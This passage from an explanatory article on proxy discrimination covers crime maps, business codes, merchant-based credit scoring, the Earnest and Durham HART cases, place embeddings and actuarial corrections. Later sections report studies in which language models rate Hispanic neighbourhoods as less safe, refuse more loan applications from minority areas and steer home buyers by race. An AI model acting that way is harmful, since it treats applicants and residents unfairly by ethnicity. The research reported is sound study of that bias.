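Some crime figures are more reliable. A killing usually leaves a body, and both the police and a doctor or coroner record the death. The Pittsburgh researchers chose serious violent crime partly because its reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. Police patrols in the study coincided with a 34% fall in such crime at temporary hot spots and a 24% fall at long-standing ones. Figures that help officers find places where people are getting hurt measure real violence.

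Crime data can therefore predict harm, as its defenders say, and a department that ignored it could leave victims without help. In 2018, researchers led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They found a way to narrow the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company did not adopt the change because it would reduce protection in the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

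But an accurate figure can still be a proxy. If South really has more killings than North, a perfect count is as good a clue to a resident's group as a distorted one. Homicide is also too rare to describe small areas. At 10 killings per 100,000 residents a year, a district of 1,000 people would average one every ten years. Models of small areas therefore tend to rely on thefts, assaults and drug offences, which are recorded less reliably.

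The usefulness of a crime rate also depends on what someone uses it to predict. A burglary rate helps to estimate the chance that a resident will be burgled, so it may help a household choose locks or an insurer estimate claims. It gives very little information about whether a resident is a burglar. Even if a different resident of South had committed each of the district's 60 recorded crimes, 940 of its 1,000 residents would have committed none of them. An employer who marked down applicants from South would be judging them largely by what had happened to their neighbours.

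### Crime maps on property websites

In December 2021 the American property site Realtor.com said it had removed the crime map from its search results to rethink the safety information it offered. The same day, its rival Redfin announced that it would not add crime data and urged other sites to drop theirs. According to Inman's *Redfin calls on real estate websites to drop crime data* (2021), Redfin cited the industry's history of redlining and the risk of reinforcing racial bias.

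Redfin's objection was partly that police figures leave out unreported crimes, while a survey that includes them also picks up any racial bias in the answers, Online Marketplaces reported. A third site, Trulia, removed its crime data a week later.

The federal government has since taken the opposite view. In April 2026 Craig Trainor, the housing department's assistant secretary for fair housing, wrote to the industry that agents do not break the Fair Housing Act merely by discussing crime or schools with clients. In *AS Trainor's DCL on Neighborhood Crime Data and School Quality*, he argued that illegal steering, or directing buyers to different areas according to their race, requires intent. He said an agent who steers every client towards low-crime areas treats all races alike.

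In the two-district town, that agent would send everyone to North, so South, where most of group B lives, would lose buyers from every group. Trainor argues only about how agents treat their clients, not about this effect or Redfin's doubts about accuracy.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act treats crime prediction about people differently from crime prediction about places. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but by February 2026 no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

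According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover forecasts about areas unless someone uses the location data to profile a person. A police force may therefore send patrols to South because a model forecasts burglaries there, even though 800 of the 1,000 residents belong to group B. If the force used the same forecast to score a resident's risk of offending, the ban could apply, but only if the score was based solely on profiling or personality traits.

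## What do business types, school averages and marketing segments reveal about people?

A statistic about a trade or a college can work much like the crime rate in the two-district town, but its link to a person is a job, a degree or a card payment instead of an address.

### Who owns which businesses

Statistical offices, banks and insurers give each business an industry code, a number for its line of work, such as construction or food services. The code doesn't record anything about the owner. But people often enter a trade through relatives or earlier migrants from the same country, who can teach them the work, lend them money or give them a first job. Men and women also still tend to train for different occupations. As a result, some trades have many owners and workers from one group.

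American surveys of firms with paid employees show the pattern. In the table, the figures for women and Hispanic owners are for 2017 and come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 Annual Business Survey* (2020). The figure for Asian owners is for 2021 and comes from the bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Data on Minority-Owned, Veteran-Owned and Women-Owned Businesses*.

| Owners | Sector | Firms in the sector | Share of the group's firms |
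|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Health care and social assistance | 192,159 | 16.9% |
| Women | Professional, scientific and technical services | 185,649 | 16.4% |
| Women | Retail | 132,894 | 11.7% |
| Hispanic | Construction | 50,187 | 15.6% |
| Asian | Accommodation and food services | 151,933 | 24% |

These percentages are easy to misread. They show how one group's firms divide among sectors, but someone who wants to guess an owner's group from an industry code needs to know what share of the sector's firms the group owns. The two are related by

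group's share of the sector = group's share of all firms × (share of the group's firms in the sector ÷ share of all firms in the sector)

In 2021, Asian owners had 642,950 of about 5.9 million firms with employees, or 10.9%. If 9% of all firms were in accommodation and food services (a round figure assumed here), compared with 23.6% of Asian-owned firms, Asian owners would have 10.9% × (23.6 ÷ 9), or about 29%, of the firms in that sector. Knowing a firm's industry code would then raise the probability that its owner is Asian from 11% to 29%, but guessing "Asian" for every restaurant and hotel would still be wrong about seven times out of ten. If 23.6% of all firms were in the sector, knowing the code would not change the probability.

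A broad sector code covers both hotels and takeaways. A code for a narrow trade, such as nail salons, can be a much stronger clue to an owner's race or other protected attributes if one group owns most of the businesses in that trade.

Even a simple fact about a business can reveal something about its owner. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Data About Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business* (2025) gives separate figures for businesses with and without employees in 2023.

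| Owners | Share of the 5.9 million firms with employees | Share of the 30.4 million businesses without |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.4% | 14.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.4% | 17.5% |
| Asian | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| White | 80.6% | 73.6% |
| Women | 22.9% | 42.3% |

If a lender served only businesses with employees, about 4% of Black-owned businesses would be eligible (201,000 of 4.6 million), compared with about 18% of white-owned ones (4.8 million of 27.2 million). The lender might have a good reason for the rule, because many of the businesses counted are side jobs (the Census Bureau includes any with receipts of at least $1,000 a year), but the rule would still exclude Black owners more often.

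### Judging people by where they shop

A card company learns the name and type of the merchant each time a customer pays. In merchant-based scoring, it uses this information to decide how much credit to give the customer.

CompuCredit, an American company that sold credit cards to people with poor credit records, did this in the 2000s. In June 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued it over several card offers. One card promised a limit of "up to $3,250". According to the FTC (2008), CompuCredit did not properly disclose that it would withhold half of the credit for the first 90 days, or that it would monitor purchases during that time and might cut the limit based on a "behavioral" scoring model.

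CEI's *Buy Amway Products, Get Drink, Play Pool*, a post by a free-market think tank, repeats a list of merchants that could count against a customer, including marriage counsellors, tyre repair shops, bars, pool halls, pawn shops and massage parlours. The post questions whether playing pool makes anyone a bad credit risk, but argues that divorce, heavy drinking and pawning possessions probably do go with money trouble. CompuCredit's general counsel, Rohit Kirpalani, defended the method in BusinessWeek, as quoted in Hitched (2008), a magazine for married couples. He argued that the company makes a new lending decision every time a customer uses a card, and said such models were "commonplace across the industry".

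In December 2008 CompuCredit settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It agreed to reverse an estimated $114 million in fees and to pay a $2.4 million penalty in a banking regulator's parallel case. Most of the settlement concerned hidden fees. The complaint about the scoring concerned its secrecy, and the terms the FTC announced required clearer disclosure but did not ban the method.

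In 2008, American Express told some cardholders by letter that it had cut their credit limits partly because other people who shopped at the same places had repaid badly. It also looked at house prices near a customer's home and at whether a small-business customer worked in a struggling industry. The company dropped the policy on shopping after a television report, according to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers*. Its staff were to tell customers that where they shopped "was never used by itself as the reason to reduce a credit line". That may be true, but where customers shopped could still have tipped the decision.

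The FTC's case did not concern race, but a list of shops can replace an address as a proxy for race. Suppose everyone in the two-district town makes three quarters of their card payments in their own district and a quarter in the other. A payment in South then comes from a South resident 75% of the time, so the chance that the customer belongs to group B is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. After a few dozen payments, the card company can be almost certain where the customer lives and can guess the customer's group correctly 80% of the time, as it could with the address. Its guesses can be more accurate still if some shops attract one group from both districts, such as a grocery that imports food from the country many of group B's families came from.

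### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, an American student lender, judged some applicants partly by how well former students of their colleges had repaid their loans. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company on 10 July 2025. Her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation without a lawsuit, gives the details.

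Earnest launched a student loan refinancing product in 2015. Its first model was a scorecard, for which staff chose the variables and weights that they thought would predict default. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. One variable was the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, which the US Department of Education calculates from the loan defaults of each institution's former students. Until 13 September 2017, every applicant's total score included a subscore for this rate.

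The office alleged that this subscore led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely than white applicants to lose points for their college. It gave no figure for the size of the gap. The mechanism is plausible because colleges differ in racial make-up and students from families with little money default more often, so colleges with many Black and Hispanic students can have higher default rates. But a college's default rate can be a poor guide to whether refinancing applicants will repay, because it includes students who dropped out, while many applicants have a degree, a salary and several years of repayments behind them.

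According to the office, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and did not check how particular inputs affected the scores. The company's rules required that its compliance officer receive written certification that any new lending criterion met its fair-lending policy, but the officer never received one.

Applicants would have had trouble finding the problem themselves. American lenders must tell people the specific reasons for refusing them credit. Earnest's employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu did not include all the educational variables in the models. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another, so an applicant whose score was lowered because of their college could receive a letter listing a different reason.

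A variable removed from one model may still influence another. The office alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, which it began offering in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If those included decisions from before September 2017, the newer model could have learned to give lower scores to the same kinds of applicants without using the default rate.

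The allegations also covered immigration status. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders).

Earnest denied the allegations and said it had settled to avoid the uncertainty of a lawsuit, so no court has decided whether the office was right. Besides paying the $2.5 million, it agreed to:

- stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings in any current or future model;
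- end the automatic refusal of people without a green card;
- test its lending models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
- set up a team to oversee its algorithms, and let staff report concerns about bias without repercussions;
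- give accurate reasons for refusals and use models that people can interpret;
- review its compliance, correct any failings and report to the office, with annual reports for three more years.

Lawyers disagree about what lenders should learn from this. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, reads the case as being about the failure to test for disparate impact, not the use of the public default rate itself. But the settlement alleges that Earnest broke federal credit law each time it used the variable, and it bans the company from using the variable even with testing. The settlement binds only Earnest, though. Another lender might have a defence if it could show that the default rate improved its predictions, which a court would have to weigh under disparate impact law.

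### Postcodes and marketing segments in Durham

Police in Durham, England, used aggregate data in decisions about people they had arrested. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast whether a suspect would commit a serious offence (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk) within two years. Suspects rated moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution. A custody officer made the final decision.

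Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), two of whom had helped to develop the tool, explain how it worked in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. It was trained on about 104,000 custody cases between 2008 and 2012 and used 34 predictors, most of them about the suspect's criminal history. Its forecast was the category that received the most votes from 509 decision trees, each built from a random sample of the cases.

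The predictors did not include ethnicity, but two of them depended on where the suspect lived. These were the first part of the home postcode and the household's type in Mosaic, a classification that the credit reference company Experian sells to marketers. Richard Webber developed Mosaic in the 1980s after working on patterns of urban deprivation, according to Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham* (2018).

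Experian's Mosaic sorted British households and postcodes into 66 types. *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018), by the privacy group Big Brother Watch, includes descriptions of them. "Asian Heritage" described extended families in cheap Victorian terraces, whose jobs, if they had any, were "generally in low paid routine occupations". "Crowded Kaleidoscope" described multicultural families in overcrowded flats, and Experian linked it to the names Abdi and Asha. Experian built the types from census figures, exam results, benefit claims, energy use and names linked to ethnicity, among other data. Because information about ethnicity went into the types, a Mosaic type can be a closer proxy for ethnicity than a crime rate is.

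That does not show that HART treated Asian suspects worse. About 97% of the people arrested in Durham were white, and the tool distinguished only the 28 most common Mosaic types in the county, which may not have included "Asian Heritage". The types probably worked mainly as a proxy for poverty there. In a city with a larger Asian population, the same input could have separated ethnic groups. Using postcodes also risked a feedback loop like the one in patrol forecasts, as Oswald and colleagues acknowledged.

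The force dropped its two location inputs separately. According to a September 2017 draft of the paper by Oswald and colleagues, it aimed to remove one of the two postcode predictors. The WIRED article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reported in 2018 that this was the first part of the postcode, which left the Mosaic type in place. Big Brother Watch revealed the use of Mosaic in April 2018 and later learned through a freedom of information request that Durham had stopped using it less than three weeks after that (Big Brother Watch, 2019).

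Experian renamed some types. "Asian Heritage" became "Large Family Living", and the description of its neighbourhoods changed from having "a strong South Asian tradition" to having "a strong community identity". If the same households stayed in the type, it would predict ethnicity exactly as well as before. The new name only makes the link harder to spot for someone reading a list of a model's inputs.

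HART's results are modest. It was right 62.8% of the time on cases from 2013. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that, for people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017, the tool was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, by the campaign group Fair Trials, calls this no better than flipping a coin, but random guessing among the three categories would be right only about a third of the time. HART was probably a little better than the fairer baseline of always answering "moderate", which would have been right for 49% of the cases that the developers used to build the tool.

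The comparison covers the period before Durham dropped Mosaic, so it can't show whether removing the type made the forecasts worse. Fair Trials counted 12,200 people the tool had assessed by 2021, and 3,292 assessments rated the suspect high risk, which made them ineligible for Checkpoint. According to Thompson, the force stopped using the tool in September 2020. It cited the work needed to keep the model up to date and within legal and ethical rules.

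### Don't insurers and lenders always group people?

All these systems judge a person by the average of a group they belong to. At a college with a default rate of 15%, 85 of every 100 borrowers did not default. A lender that rates all 100 as riskier misjudges most of them, and none of them can correct the mistake by repaying on time, because the rate is based on what other people did.

Insurers and lenders can reply that they have to rely on group averages. Nobody can observe in advance whether a particular person will default next year, so every forecast rests on what happened to similar people. Even a missed payment lowers a personal credit score only because other people who missed payments often went on to default. Insurance depends on group averages too, so an objection to any use of them would rule it out.

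The reply is right about grouping in general, but it doesn't justify every group. Actuaries, the statisticians who price insurance, have a standard formula for combining a group average with what they know about one person:

estimate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × group average, where *Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of years in the person's own record, and *k* is the number of years it takes for that record to count as much as the group average. If members of the group differ widely from one another, *k* is small and the personal record soon outweighs the group average. If they are similar, or if a single year's result depends mostly on luck, *k* is large.

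Suppose shoppers at a certain store miss an average of 0.6 payments a year, and *k* is 2. For a customer with no record, the best estimate is 0.6. For a customer who has missed no payments in eight years, *Z* is 0.8 and the estimate falls to 0.12. A card company that used only the store average would overestimate this customer's missed payments by a factor of five.

This is why the stage at which a company uses a group average matters. A lender has more reason to consider the college of an 18-year-old with no credit history than the college of someone refinancing a loan after years of repayments. American Express was cutting the credit limits of existing customers, whose payments it could see. The average may still add useful information to a long personal record, but a company has to test whether it does. The Massachusetts office alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for deciding whether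 the variables on its scorecard predicted default.

A group average that passes such a test can still be a proxy for race, but replacing the model with human judgement may not help. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because unaided officers are also biased and inconsistent, in ways that are harder to measure.

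Until 2018, Earnest's human underwriters could overrule the model, and the office alleged that some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes as a result. The underwriters relied partly on the theory that certain careers, degrees and jobs lead to high incomes. They could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm even when the model's score would have meant a higher rate.

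## Do language models and image models recover ethnicity from places?

Anyone who read the list of variables in Earnest's scorecard could find the college default rate and remove it. A language model given only an applicant's address has no variable to remove for the district's crime rate or ethnic make-up, but the descriptions of places in its training text can affect its answer. An image model turns a satellite or street picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture and that other models can use as inputs. None of these numbers is labelled "share of Black residents", so nobody can find that variable and delete it.

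The three conditions from the two-district town still apply, but the link between a place and its statistics is now stored inside the model rather than in a table. A lender could remove the crime rate from every file with little effect if the files still named the district "South" and the model's training text had described it.

### Cars in Street View

*Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017) is an early demonstration that relied on cars. The researchers used 50 million Street View images of 200 American cities, most of them from 2013. Their software found 22 million vehicles, about 8% of all vehicles in the country, and sorted them into 2,657 categories by features such as make, model and year. In counties whose names begin with A, B or C, the researchers linked the mix of vehicles in each area to census figures,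 then used that link to estimate the figures everywhere else.

Across 165 cities not used to train the method, its estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual Asian share of residents, 0.81 with the Black share, 0.77 with the white share and 0.82 with median household income. Hondas and Toyotas were associated with Asian neighbourhoods, Buicks and Oldsmobiles with Black ones, and pickup trucks and Volkswagens with white ones. Across ZIP codes within Seattle, the correlation was 0.84 for the white share but 0.58 for the Black share, so the estimates accounted for only about a third of the variation in the Black share.

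### Embeddings of places

Gebru and colleagues chose cars because they expected cars to indicate something about their owners. Researchers don't have to choose a feature like this for newer image models, which learn mostly by filling in missing parts of satellite images. Nobody trains these models to recognise ethnic groups.

Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*, tested six such models on 82,646 American census tracts. They summarised each tract's embeddings, trained a standard prediction method to estimate census figures from them, and checked the estimates in ten states left out of the training. The table gives R², the share of the variation between tracts that the estimates account for. Always guessing the average would score about 0.

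| Image model | Share of residents from minorities | Median family income |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth Foundations | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 Tiny | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 300M | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| OlmoEarth-1.2 Nano | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| OlmoEarth-1.2 Base | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Clay v1.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

All six sets of embeddings predicted ethnic make-up better than they predicted income. The most likely explanation is housing, since the embeddings were best at predicting the share of homes that are rented and the share in large blocks of flats. Hendrix and colleagues did not compare tracts with similar housing, so the embeddings may contain no information about ethnicity beyond what buildings and density reveal. They would still act as a proxy wherever a minority lives mostly in flats, because a model that can recognise flats can separate the groups.

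Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, tested income, but not ethnic shares, in six metropolitan areas. AlphaEarth's embeddings reached an R² of 0.44, twice the figure in the table. One probable reason is that the study split small areas at random into training and test sets, so a test area often had neighbours in the training set. Hendrix and colleagues held back whole states, which made the task harder. The random split may be closer to practice, because a lender can look up census figures for the cities where it works.

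Embeddings can also be built from records of what people do. *Pretrained Mobility Transformer* (2024) describes a model trained on people's movements between small areas. In three metropolitan areas, its embeddings of Black-majority areas resembled one another more than they resembled those of white-majority areas. Black-majority areas are often next to each other, which may explain part of this. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Nerini, Borile and colleagues (2026) built embeddings of businesses from records of which users interacted with them, and found that the embeddings carry information about the income and social make-up of the clientele and the neighbourhood. A card company could therefore drop merchant codes and still have much the same information in embeddings like these.

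*Earth AI* (2025) describes Google's model of population dynamics, which combines data on maps, search trends and how busy places are into one embedding for each region, such as a postal code, in 17 countries. Google says the process preserves privacy. That protects individuals, but the embedding can still separate one postal code from another, just as the crime rate separates North from South.

A model may predict high prices from a photograph of a Manhattan street because it recognises Manhattan, as Tan (2026) points out in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*. Tan compared three lightweight models' estimates from photographs with figures for nearby areas. For house prices and population, the nearby figures did at least as well as the photographs. When Tan added a false record to the prompt, the models' estimates usually moved towards it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving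 exposure segregation with open urban imagery*, had more success with images, using a model they had trained for the purpose. In 10,030 American communities, its estimates of how little different income groups mix had a correlation of 0.77 with phone location data. High fences and purely residential blocks were associated with less mixing. The study measured income groups only, so it is not direct evidence about ethnicity.

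### What a changed answer proves

The obvious way to test whether a language model's answers depend on place is to change only the address in a prompt. Suppose a model rates North 7 out of 10 for safety and South 4. Its answers do depend on place, but South has both more crime and more members of group B, and the ratings can't show which of the two affected its rating.

A third district, East, with South's crime rate of 60 and North's ethnic makeup (20% in group B), would help separate the effect of crime from that of ethnicity. A rating of about 4 for East would mean the model was responding to crime, while a rating of about 7 would mean it was responding to who lives there or to something else that North and East share. Real cities may have few districts like East, because segregation has linked ethnic makeup to crime rates.

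### Safety ratings in Chicago and Los Angeles

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven language models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighbourhoods, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). The prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both.

Most models' ratings varied little when the models had only coordinates. In Chicago, six of the seven models' ratings had a standard deviation of less than 0.13 points across neighbourhoods, and only GPT-4o's varied much. With neighbourhood names, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 1.7. The names carried information, since every model gave lower ratings to Chicago neighbourhoods with more recorded violence. Ratings also fell as the Black share of residents rose, but in Chicago that share has a correlation of 0.75 with violent crime. Nguyen and Lin could find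 only eight pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime and different racial makeup, too few to separate the effect of race from that of crime.

The Los Angeles comparison used 28 pairs of neighbourhoods. In each pair, one neighbourhood was at least half Hispanic, the other was at most a quarter Hispanic, and the two had similar rates of recorded violent crime. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods lower. The last column comes from a separate calculation that also holds household income constant.

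| Language model | Average gap between paired neighbourhoods (points) | Change in rating per standard deviation of Hispanic share, with crime and income held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.76 | −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −1.24 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.19 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o | −1.87 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −2.30 | −0.52 |

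GPT-4o-mini scores a neighbourhood 1.14 points lower when 78% of its residents are Hispanic than when 11% are, even if crime and income are the same.

This is good evidence of sensitivity to ethnicity, but the pairs match on recorded crime rather than actual crime. If victims in heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods report crimes less often, as victims in some districts of Bogotá did, those neighbourhoods are more dangerous than the records show, and part of the gap is justified.

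To test whether models use ethnicity only to fill in for a crime rate that the prompt leaves out, Nguyen and Lin told GPT-4o-mini where each neighbourhood ranked for crime within its city. In Los Angeles, the correlation between the name's effect and the Hispanic share did not weaken (it went from −0.59 to −0.68), and in Chicago the correlation with the Black share shrank only from −0.50 to −0.33. They also moved names to the wrong city, asking for instance about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", and the new ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the old ones. They conclude that the rating depends on the name and not the place, though the model may have treated the wrong city as a slip and answered about the Englewood in Chicago.

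Hiding a neighbourhood's name is a poor remedy. When the models were given only coordinates, the gap between paired neighbourhoods disappeared for six of the seven, but nearly all the useful information about crime disappeared too.

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o models. DeepSeek V4, released in 2026, is the newest of the seven models and had the largest gap between pairs. In Los Angeles, the models that knew the city's geography better also marked Hispanic neighbourhoods down more. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect newer models to avoid the problem.

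### Mortgage decisions

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran a similar test on 8,373 real loan applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four language models twice, once with the original area's figures and once with those of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with nearly the same relative income. The applicant's own income, debts and loan stayed the same.

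Llama-3.1-8B refused more of the original minority-area applications than of their white-area versions in all 15 combinations of state and group. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the white-area versions. A version of Llama adapted for finance showed significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen2.5-7B did in 11. Mistral-7B refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-area versions.

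Because income was nearly equal, this is stronger evidence of sensitivity to ethnicity than a change of address alone would be. But the prompt stated the area's minority percentage, so the models did not have to infer it. The experiment shows that the models used the figure when they had it, but not that they would treat an applicant the same way if the prompt gave only a street address.

The prompts also left out credit scores, savings and employment history, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas in 7 of the 15 combinations, although it had no credit information about anyone.

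Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling the models to act as fair-lending examiners widened the gap for both Llama models. The prompts used a generic chat format instead of each model's own, which may have weakened the instructions. Agarwal and colleagues tested only four small, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and lenders are more likely to use larger commercial ones.

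### From race to ZIP code

Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, tested the reverse: whether a home buyer's race affects the places language models suggest. They told seven models that the buyer was Black, Hispanic or white, or left race out, and asked for five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. Some prompts added preferences, such as a home for a family. They collected 20,160 data points.

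When the prompt gave only the buyer's race, at least one of the seven models in every city steered Black buyers towards ZIP codes with more Black residents, and at least one steered white buyers towards ZIP codes with more white residents. Outside Los Angeles, generally only one model steered Black buyers this way. The number of models that steered buyers usually rose when the prompt also included the buyer's wishes. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black buyers looking for a family home to mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side, but sent buyers of other backgrounds with the same wishes mainly to ZIP codes on the North Side. In Houston, some models steered Black and Hispanic buyers away from areas where their own group was concentrated.

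These models evidently link ZIP codes with ethnic groups, though the link may come from assumptions about money. A model that assumes a Black buyer has less to spend will suggest cheaper areas, where more Black people may live. The steering mostly disappeared outside Houston when the buyer mentioned a budget and a commute. This fits the explanation, although a commute also narrows the choice of areas. Samad and colleagues note that all seven models were no longer the latest versions by the time they published, and they ask others to repeat the test.

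### Names and addresses together

Most real files contain a name as well as an address. One standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. It misclassifies Black people more often in richer areas, because it treats living in a mostly white area as evidence that a person is white. Among Black voters in North Carolina, its error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for every additional $10,000 of neighbourhood income, according to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026). The error rate of a language model working from the voter records did not rise with income, probably because the model weighs location less rigidly. In the two-district town, such a model might correctly identify some of the 200 members of group B in North, all of whom are misclassified by a guess from the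 address alone.

However, models don't respond to every clue in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. It also cites Vohra and Ravikiran, who varied only the applicant's name in hiring, lending and medical triage and found no effect in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for multiple testing. So a company that varies only names and finds no difference still doesn't know how its model treats addresses.

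## Does leaving race out of a model keep it out?

An unaware model has no column for race, but its predictions can still include the effect of race. Suppose members of one group cost an insurer more on average, and the insurer deletes the column showing who belongs to that group. The extra cost is still in the claims records, so a model fitted to those records will link it to any remaining column that varies with group membership. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias.

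The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* illustrates the problem with an example about cat food. Someone wants to predict how much cat food each member of a household eats, and the best predictor is species. If they delete species but keep hours spent napping, the model can treat anyone who naps 16 hours a day as a cat. Napping then raises the forecast even for a teenager who sleeps late, although it doesn't cause anyone to eat cat food.

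When the only remaining variable is the district and the omitted one is the group, the bias has a simple formula:

price in South − price in North = *β* + *γ* × (*s*(South) − *s*(North))

Here *β* is how much more a person of either group costs if they live in South, *γ* is how much more a person in either district costs if they belong to group B, and *s* is group B's share of a district's residents. The second term is the bias, which disappears only if the two groups cost the same within each district or group B's share is the same in both districts.

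### Insurance prices in the two-district town

Suppose one insurer covers everyone in the town. A resident's expected cost is 100 a year, plus 20 for living in South, plus 40 for belonging to group B.

| | A in North | B in North | A in South | B in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Expected cost | 100 | 140 | 120 | 160 |
| Unaware price | 108 | 108 | 152 | 152 |

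Under the unaware model, the insurer charges each district its average cost, which is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 140 = 108 in North and 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 160 = 152 in South. Living in South accounts for 20 of the 44 difference. The other 24 is group B's extra cost of 40 per person multiplied by the difference in its share of the two districts, 40 × (0.8 − 0.2), which the insurer charges through the district.

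A member of group A in South pays 32 more than they cost the insurer, entirely because of the group their neighbours belong to, while a member of group B in North pays 32 less. On average, group B members pay 143.2 and group A members pay 116.8, a gap of 26.4. The gap would have been 52 if the insurer had used the group openly, so leaving the group out roughly halves it.

### Averaging the group out

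The usual correction starts by adding the protected attribute back to the model. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed it for models that set prices or determine eligibility. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, arrived at essentially the same procedure for insurers and worked out its mathematics.

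The insurer first fits a model with both the district and the group, which lets it estimate the 20 and the 40 separately. For each district, it then calculates what a member of group A and a member of group B would cost, and averages the two figures using each group's share of the whole town. Both the unaware price and the corrected price are weighted averages of the same costs:

unaware price = cost if A × share of A in the district + cost if B × share of B in the district

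corrected price = cost if A × share of A in the town + cost if B × share of B in the town

Each group makes up half the town, so the corrected price is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 140 = 120 in North and 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 160 = 140 in South. The difference is now 20, which is the district's own effect. The insurer needs data on group membership to fit the model, but it can quote a price without asking a new customer which group they belong to.

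These are also the prices that an unaware model would charge if the two groups were spread evenly across the town. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, use this property to define proxy discrimination. Pricing avoids it if two sets of customers that differ only in how the protected attribute is related to the other inputs get the same prices.

Members of group B still pay 136 on average, compared with 124 for members of group A, because more of group B lives in South. The correction reduces the gap from 26.4 to 12.

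Corrected prices don't always add up to the right total. In an invented health insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues, smokers make an average of 0.229 claims each. Women claim more often than men, and they make up 85% of smokers but only 44.8% of all customers. The correction lowers the smokers' rate to 0.200 and raises the non-smokers' rate from 0.176 to 0.184. The new rates imply 110.77 claims, but the customers made 112. This shortfall arises because the difference between women and men is larger among smokers. When the effects simply add up, as they do in the town, there is no shortfall. An insurer can remove it by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of 44.8%. In a larger simulation with 100,000 customers, the shortfall was only about 0.2%.

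### What the correction costs in accuracy

The next table compares the prices with what residents are expected to cost. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the two. The model in the third row comes from a search described below.

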